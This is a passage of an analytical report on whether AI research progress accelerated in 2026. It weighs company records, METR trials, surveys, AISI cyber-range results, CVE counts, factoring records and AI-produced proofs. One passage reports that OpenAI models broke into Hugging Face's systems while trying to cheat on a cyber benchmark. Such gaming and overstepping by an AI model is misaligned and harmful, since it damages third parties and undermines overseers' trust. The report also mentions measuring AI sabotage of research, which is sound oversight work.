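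METR's inspection is useful confirmation from people who can see the unredacted data, but it is not a second measurement, because METR and Anthropic worked from the same internal records. Anthropic's motives are also mixed. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose anything that might later count as a hidden risk, and a claim of record-speed improvement may attract investors. But crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to expensive security work, so it had reason not to announce the crossing lightly.

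## Records, trials and surveys of AI-assisted research

METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Everyone else has to judge AI's role in research from what the companies publish about their own work, from experiments with programmers and from surveys. This evidence can show changes in how researchers work months before benchmark scores reflect them. Scores lag because a better research process only affects them once a company has trained a model with the results (METR 2026). But most of the figures measure activity, and estimating a rate of progress from activity takes several uncertain steps.

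### OpenAI's records of delegated research

OpenAI published detailed records in September and November 2026. The best known figure is its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These are real tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to their coding agents, so there is no answer key. For the September report, OpenAI had another AI agent classify the outcome of each session. It sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need, dropped sessions with an uncertain outcome, and left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Dropping the uncertain sessions probably removes many tasks that call for judgement, since their outcomes are the hardest to classify.

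The September figures also counted tasks on which a person had stepped in, and people stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. The November figures cover tasks that agents finished on their own. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method between the two reports, so their figures don't form a single series.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that researchers also changed what they delegated, and that better choices could raise the success rate without better agents. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task: monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for inference (running finished models), where they succeed 25% of the time. With the same agents, the overall success rate would be 52% if half the tasks were monitoring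 and about 66% if three quarters were.

Most of the rise from 23% to 46% is probably real. To produce all of it, monitoring's share of the tasks would have had to grow by 43 percentage points in seven months, which seems unlikely. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would normally lower the success rate.

Success rates also vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at only 35% of attempts to launch a training run. In broader categories, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

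Usage has grown faster than success. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. By October, agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, eleven times as much as in May. These figures are weak evidence of progress, because a researcher who runs four agents and throws away most of their work raises all the figures. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot too.

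OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for stuck experiments. These changes suggest that agents have removed a source of delay. They may be more informative than more prominent indicators because nobody had a reason to exaggerate them.

Agents have contributed much less to the ideas behind new models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.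 Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

This small set of interviews covers only a few ideas, so it can't show how quickly AI's contribution is growing. But the interviews concern the kind of work most likely to hold back a takeoff, and high-level planning was still only a tiny part of what agents wrote in August.

### Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up

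In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, according to the iXBT article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. In a survey of 12 senior staff, people remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out what had gone wrong in training.

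Google DeepMind's capability index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April and 0.118 points a month after, an increase of 30% in the rate. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance or a real acceleration that a few months of data can't confirm. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were also only 30%, so the two companies' results conflict less than their headlines do. Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the index's trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

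Its leaders have been more enthusiastic. In the same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was beginning to move toward recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to make their successors. Vihan Jain, who leads the lab's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that the loop speeds up when the team refining the model after its main training asks for more use of Argon instead of more chips. But a lab can use AI heavily to build a model, and consider it indispensable, without finishing the next model any sooner. The October report is better evidence because it compares rates of progress, although the comparison is weak.

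Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a percentage that looks like the share of research AI now does, but they count different things.

| Company | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finish alone | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Anthropic | Research and development work led by Claude | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
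| Google DeepMind | Code changes fully delegated to an agent | 7.5% (April) | 11.9% (September) |

OpenAI's figure leaves out work that researchers never delegate, so agents could succeed at every task they received and still do only a small part of the research. Anthropic's figure covers all of the company's AI research and development, weighted by human working time, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's 26% is striking, but Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision.

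### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research this implies, but he stresses that the conclusions are his own and that others at METR disagree.

Let *M* be the growth in code output and β the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. In the simplest economic model, if AI helps only with code, a researcher's total output multiplies by

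uplift = *M*^β

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa finds that changing this assumption has little effect on the estimated uplift. If code is a poor substitute for the other work, people who can code faster spend less time coding and more on the work that limits their progress. An eightfold rise in code output then implies that coding became about 23 times as fast, while its share of the working day fell from 50% to 17%. The freed time still gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is an excellent substitute, researchers code almost all day, so the same eightfold rise implies that coding became only about four times as fast, and the uplift is 3.1.

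The share of time previously spent on coding matters much more. The uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa also assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, developers' added code was somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. However, longer code probably doesn't explain most of the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models don't write much longer code than earlier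 ones.

Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. People write such code only because it now takes little effort. If half of the 4.4-fold output were worthless for research, useful output would have risen 2.2-fold and the uplift would be about 1.5.

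Kwa estimates about 2.5, although the plausible range is wide in both directions because AI may also help with work other than coding. The growth is more informative than the level. By the same formula, going from 2.5 to 8 times the old code output raises the uplift from 1.6 to 2.8 in about six months. If the wordiness and the share of useless code stayed about the same over that period, both figures would be lower, but the uplift would still have risen.

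### METR's trials with programmers

Researchers running a randomized trial don't have to guess what people would have done without AI. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI.

This result is out of date, though people still cite it against claims of an AI speed-up. It concerns tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used by people who had little experience with them. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

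| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same people, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new people, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change is large for the returning developers, but both intervals in the second trial include zero, and METR does not consider either estimate reliable.

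The main problem with METR's trial was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but not the rest. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 30, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 28 hours without AI and 24 with it, so the measured saving is 14%. METR therefore thinks its raw results are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves.

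Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR has considered giving everyone the same fixed tasks, or assigning AI use by developer instead of by task. The second option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would give anyone who dislikes working without AI even more reason to stay away.

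METR's two trials show that AI's effect on programmers has probably improved a good deal since early 2025. But we can't use them to estimate the effect at Anthropic or OpenAI in late 2026, because staff at AI companies have newer models and far more computing power than the open-source developers in the trials. A better trial of open-source developers would still leave that large gap.

### What researchers report about themselves

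Surveys can reach people who work at AI companies. Anthropic's staff have estimated AI's effect on their own work at about 2 times, then 4 times in March 2026, and more recently 12 times. METR treats even the last figure as very weak evidence.

One reason comes from the 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them slower. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. But if Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, 12 would only drop to about 8, so a bias of that size can't explain most of the gap between their answers and Kwa's estimate.

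More of the gap probably comes from how people interpret the question. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in five minutes instead of an hour may report a twelvefold speed-up. But if the chart was worth only ten minutes of their time, they would never have made it by hand, and AI has gained them about five minutes of value, not 55. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to asking how much AI speeds up people's current work, since AI changes which work they do.

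It is clearer to ask survey respondents how much faster all researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do now. This is serial uplift. Parallel uplift is the number of extra researchers needed to make up for losing AI. It is normally the larger number, because colleagues duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If the question is vague, a respondent who answers 12 could mean either measure or neither.

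In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and recommended a larger sample. These flaws affect the level more than the trend. If Anthropic had asked the same people the same question each time, a rise from 4 to 12 would be fair evidence that AI's help had grown, even if both numbers were too high. But the polls were informal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from changes in the question or the respondents.

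OpenAI asked about trade-offs instead. Among 101 respondents, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team with 60% of its people and the agents is as good as a full team without them, the agents multiply the value of each person by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and some people may have assumed they could fall back on older agents, in which case the total benefit of AI would be larger than this estimate. Even so, people probably think harder about what they would give up than about how much faster they feel.

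### From uplift to progress

Because research also depends on computing power, progress speeds up by less than the uplift. A common way to express this is to raise the uplift to a power below 1. With an illustrative exponent of 0.4 and a fixed amount of computing power,

speed-up in progress = uplift^0.4

Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rougher but more generous exponent of 0.55. The table applies both exponents to the estimates so far, including the outside estimate of 1.6 that Benjamin Todd favoured in the spring.

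| Estimate | Uplift | Progress (exponent 0.4) | Progress (exponent 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's preferred figure | 1.6 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| OpenAI staff, headcount trade | 1.7 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Kwa | 2.5 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic staff, latest polls | 12 | 2.7 times | 3.9 times |

With an exponent of 0.4, AI has to make researchers 5.7 times as productive to double the rate of progress, or 3.5 times as productive if the exponent is 0.55. This explains how Anthropic could say in April that AI's effect was well short of doubling its progress, even though its staff reported a fourfold uplift and its code output was growing several-fold.

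The same calculation can estimate the uplift needed to produce a given increase in progress. METR's estimates imply that AI multiplies Anthropic's progress by about 1.7, which would require an uplift of 3.8 with the lower exponent or 2.6 with the higher one. Kwa's figure is close to 2.6. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody has measured the exponent well, and different choices of exponent and survey can give almost any answer from "barely noticeable" to "more than doubled".

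An uplift that stays at 4 also produces only one trend break, after which progress stays 1.7 times as fast as before. Each doubling of the rate of progress would require uplift to grow 5.7-fold, or more if ideas get harder to find. The growth of uplift therefore matters more for a takeoff than its current value, but the surveys, which have the longest record of that growth, are the weakest source.

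### Naam's comparison with real work

Ramez Naam thinks forecasts should be based on records from inside the companies instead of benchmarks. In Naam's reading of the data, agents complete 80% of real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between real work and benchmark estimates come from these figures. The forecasts in the original *AI 2027* scenario are too high by a factor of more than 100.

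The gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work matters for acceleration only if it is growing. A constant gap delays a takeoff but doesn't make it less likely. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on both doubles every four months, performance on real work is 20 months behind and improving just as fast.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's finding that the gap grew between June and October 2026. The S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Two success rates are enough to determine both, assuming a typical length of 2.8 hours for tasks of two to four hours and 5.7 hours for tasks of four to eight hours.

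| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row supports Naam. In the 50% row, growth is only slightly slower than the benchmark trend of about four months. Both rows come from the same success rates, but they differ so much because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% row is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. Changes in the task mix affect both rows.

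The 80% horizon is also sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. If one task in ten is impossible or too vague, agents have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is, they have to complete all the others. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it is uncertain, and an error in it would affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one.

Which threshold matters depends on the work. When a computer or a researcher can easily check a result, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful, because researchers can run it again. When mistakes are expensive or hard to notice, as in a large training run, even 80% may be too low. Naam has therefore found a weakness in forecasts that assume reliable autonomous research. His evidence does not show that AI's help to researchers is growing slowly, because much of that help is with work they can check.

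The published figures also can't show whether growth on real work has sped up or slowed down. The March and October figures give only one growth rate, and detecting a change in that rate would require a figure from at least one more date, with the same method used for all dates.

### What companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several would fill gaps in the evidence above:

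- Time-tracking software could record how much of the day researchers spend coding, checking AI's output and designing experiments.
- Trials could compare people, AI agents and mixed teams on the same research tasks.
- Companies could calculate how much less computing power they need each year to reach a given test score.
- They could report how they divide their computing power between research activities, and how much of their research budget goes on computing power instead of staff.
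- Surveys could ask how far AI was involved in major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run.

Time records would be especially useful for Kwa's calculation. His model gives nearly the same uplift whether researchers now spend 17% or 95% of their time coding, but at 17%, other work is the bottleneck and speeding up coding further would add little. Records from before AI would also replace the assumption that coding took up half of researchers' time, which affects the result far more than the current share does.

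Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the measures together because none is sufficient alone. Headcount might fall as AI takes over research, but it could also rise because people become more valuable while they are the bottleneck. Gains in computing efficiency measure progress directly, but companies can also get them from larger training runs or better data without any help from AI. The researchers also propose measures of human oversight, including how often AI systems try to sabotage research and how many errors in the systems' work get past human reviewers.

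Some of this information is commercially sensitive. The paper suggests that companies could give governments confidential data on computing power, spending and AI's part in major decisions, and that governments could publish industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide an acceleration at a single company, where a takeoff would probably begin.

OpenAI argues that AI companies should be legally required to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. This requirement would make it harder for companies to publish only flattering or harmless figures. It would also apply to Anthropic, which Naam criticises for releasing less detail than OpenAI. It would help most if it also set standard definitions. At present, OpenAI counts delegated tasks, Anthropic counts work led by Claude, and Google DeepMind counts code changes. OpenAI also changed its own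 method within three months. Even a crude measure would be more useful for detecting acceleration if every company calculated it the same way each quarter.

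## Cyber results and mathematical proofs

AI companies' figures on their own research depend on what each company chooses to count. Outsiders can check some other results more directly, because a model either takes over a test network or fails, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Many results like these appeared in quick succession in 2026. They are strong evidence of how capable the best models have become, but much weaker evidence that progress is speeding up.

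### Doubling times on cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures time horizons for cyber tasks much as METR does for software. The tasks ask a model to find and use weaknesses in self-contained practice systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

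AISI calls this an acceleration, but it is comparing two estimates made three months apart, not finding a break within one set of data. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, provides better evidence of a break, using 291 tasks and tests of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Since the longer period includes the faster growth since 2024, growth before 2024 must have been slower than the 9.8-month figure suggests.

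Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

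The doubling time also depends on how many tokens a model may use on each task. AISI sets the limit at 2.5 million for its trend, which keeps old and new models comparable but stops many long attempts early.

| Horizon | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, 80% success (AISI) | about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens | about 14 hours with 50 million |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% success (Lyptus) | 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours with 10 million |

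Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so raising the budget steepens the trend as well as improving results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9. An evaluator that raised its budget every year could therefore measure an acceleration even if the models improved at a constant rate. Holding the budget fixed could instead understate progress, because tokens keep getting cheaper and people can afford to use more of them.

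### Zero Energy

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

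AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody planted a way in. Two models released in 2026 solved it, although AISI had predicted that none would, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The table combines run counts from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, with times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

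| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models had no human help, and larger budgets or better tools might have improved the results.

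The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". The missed forecast gives some support to the word "acceleration", because AISI has tested more models on such networks than almost anyone. But AISI changed test ranges between April and December, and the ranges have no common scale. The fall in median time is closer to a measure of the rate of improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months after GPT-6 Astra and was 2.8 times as fast, but comparing two models can't show whether improvement has sped up.

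These abilities also work outside simulations. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark (Epoch AI, 2026).

### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

A security flaw found in software usually gets an entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, while another count gave 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the firm is seeing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributes the volume to language models (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

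The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) show when the surge happened.

| Month in 2026 | New CVE entries | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| April | 5,649 | −5% |
| May | 6,824 | +21% |
| June | 7,815 | +15% |
| July | 9,756 | +25% |
| August | 12,252 | +26% |
| September | 14,922 | +22% |
| October | 17,001 | +14% |
| November | 17,223 | +1% |

Reports of serious flaws increased even faster at first. The 21 major software organisations that Epoch AI tracks published about 2,500 entries for high- and critical-severity flaws in July, five times their highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

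From April to October the total doubled about every four months, close to AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks, though this is probably a coincidence. Growth then nearly stopped in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out. This doesn't show that AI stopped improving, because the count depends on too many other things.

The most important factor is how hard people look for flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in free use. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code when Mythos Preview searched it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is unusually well checked, but it is one of the few cases in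 which the new model searched code that older tools had already covered. Much of Mythos Preview's advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms, which saves human time and could greatly increase the count of flaws even if the model is not much better at finding them.

Reporting rules also affect the number of entries. The Linux project gained the right to issue its own entries in February 2024 and then issued them for thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, notes that published entries have grown partly because more organisations may now issue them.

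Entries also carry the date of publication, which can be months after discovery. By late May, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had helped find more than ten thousand serious flaws, but VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 entries by 9 November. A backlog of that size could keep the count high for months even if everyone stopped searching. The count could also level off when the people who check and publish reports can't work any faster, which is one possible reason for the pause in November.

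Forecasters considered a surge possible before Mythos existed. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams predicted about 59,000 entries for the year but gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). If December matches November, the total will be about 123,000.

### Why the exploited share hardly changed

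Attackers have used only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed about the same. But if the share holds while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number that attackers use also doubles.

Software flaws found by AI don't seem unusually attractive to attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%) in VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026. With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be from 0.8% to 2.2%. Many people searching with AI are defenders, who can often fix a flaw before they publish it. Attackers also have limited time and prefer popular software they can reach over the internet, so most flaws are of no use to them however many there are. The number of flaws attackers used within a month of publication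 stayed at roughly 200 in the first half of the year, even as the number of published flaws rose.

The share may still rise. In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Much of the exploitation of flaws from October and November would therefore not appear in the list until 2027. Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share, because wider rights to issue entries increased the number of published flaws but not the number exploited. For judging the pace of AI progress, the stable share mainly shows that the number of entries is a poor measure of how much attackers' capabilities have grown.

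### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA is a common encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into its two primes. Researchers test its strength by trying to factor a published list of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September.

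Factoring has a natural scale, because mathematicians know roughly how much calculation the best method for ordinary computers needs. For a number *N*, the work grows approximately as

exp(1.92 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

| Size of the number | Calculation compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 times |
| 896 bits | 6.7 times |
| 1024 bits | about 200 times |

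Together, the two records advanced the frontier of factoring by a factor of 6.7 in about six and a half years, or one doubling every 2.4 years. That is slow enough that ordinary improvements in chips could explain most of it. The 16 days look dramatic mainly because nobody had broken the record for so long. Someone with enough machines and a reason to try could probably have broken it earlier.

The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI companies own in huge quantities, and then ran it on idle machines. They did not invent a new way to factor numbers. People supplied the mathematics and most of the software, and the agents did the engineering to adapt it, which takes specialist knowledge and a lot of patience. The project would have failed without the people, the agents or the machines, so dividing the credit into percentages makes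 no sense. The second record needed only about 2.6 times as much calculation as the first, so it could have come from using more machines and is weak evidence that the agents had improved between the two records.

It is more telling that agents from two companies did the same kind of work within weeks of each other. By September, more than one model evidently had this level of engineering skill. Weis says that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys. That would take about 30 times as much computation as the 896-bit record, which depends more on money and hardware than on better AI.

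### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs

Extra hardware and existing software explain less of the results in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it in November 2026. The proof was first 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Anthropic also proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, which is a problem related to P versus NP. Google has since produced proofs of its own.

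On 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, which is roughly a smaller part of the space that the operator maps into itself. The answer is no. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

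These proofs are about the best possible evidence of ability. Nobody knew the answers, so the models can't have memorised them, and a wrong proof would fail the checks. But it is much harder to use the proofs to measure the pace of progress. A proof's length doesn't show how difficult the problem was. The published solution to the invariant subspace problem takes up five pages, while the first version of the Riemann proof would have filled a library. A problem's age is a poor guide too, because some old problems have attracted far more effort than others. A list of successes also leaves out how many problems the models failed to solve and how much computing power each attempt used.

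Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, changed his forecast largely because of mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Anyone who had thought such proofs were many years off should shorten their forecasts. But much of AI research can't be checked as easily as a proof.

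### How steady progress produces a burst of firsts

AI that improves at a constant rate can still solve a sudden run of problems. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve. AI starts at a level three standard deviations below the average problem, rises by half a standard deviation each quarter, and solves every problem below its level.

| Quarter | Newly solved problems |
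|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 4 | 92 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 6 | 191 |
| 7 | 191 |
| 8 | 150 |

The number of solutions per quarter grows about eighteenfold within the first year and later falls, although the AI's pace stays constant. If the pace doubled after the second quarter, the third would bring 136 solutions instead of 44. But an observer who saw 136 could not tell whether the pace had doubled or the AI had reached a large group of similar problems at a steady pace.

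Something like this may have happened in mathematics. AI began to solve famous open problems when its math test scores were not rising much faster than before, which is consistent with a threshold. Attention may have added to the effect, because companies have good reason to try their best models on other famous problems once one has been solved. A real acceleration could still be part of the cause, since OpenAI's run of solved problems began during the steep fall in its pretraining loss.

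Long tasks also have a threshold, because a model has to complete every step. On a range with 32 steps, a model that has an 8% chance of failing each step and can't recover would complete the whole attack about 7% of the time. Cutting the failure rate to 4% raises this to 27%, and cutting it to 2% raises it to 52%. Real agents can often go back and try again, so these numbers don't apply directly to AISI's ranges. But they show how a model can go from rarely finishing to finishing more than half the time without any unusual improvement in its underlying skills.

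### From firsts to a rate

Each first-time result sets a minimum for what AI could do on that date, however the trend is later interpreted. By December 2026, frontier models could take over a small but well-secured network without help and settle mathematical problems that had been open for generations.

Estimating the rate of progress requires several dated results on problems of known difficulty, each obtained with similar effort. AISI could produce such a series by running every new model on Zero Energy with the same budget and recording the time and cost. Software companies could measure progress in finding vulnerabilities by testing each new model on the same copy of old code, with the known flaws still in it. Mathematicians could rank open problems by difficulty before anyone gives them to a model, though they would probably disagree about the ranking. Results from different fields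 do not independently confirm a faster pace, because the same few models produced most of them.

We can use AISI's trend to check roughly whether solving Zero Energy required an acceleration. With the larger token budget, the best models up to April 2026 had a cyber horizon of about 14 hours. Seven more months of doubling every 4.7 months would bring it to about 39 hours, or about 75 hours at the steeper pace AISI found with larger budgets. If Zero Energy would take an expert about a working week, models would have gone from failing to solving it in those seven months with no change in the trend.

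## Release cadence

In spring 2026, AI seemed to be accelerating partly because new models arrived so quickly. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and that Mythos Preview followed two months later. The interval between releases measures how often a company decides that a new model is worth putting out. It says nothing about how much better the new model is, which is the other half of the calculation:

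rate of progress = gain per release / interval between releases

Suppose one company releases one model a year and gains 12 points on a benchmark index, while another releases three models a year and gains 4 points each time. Both improve by 12 points a year, but counting releases would make the second seem to progress three times as fast.

### Intervals since 2023

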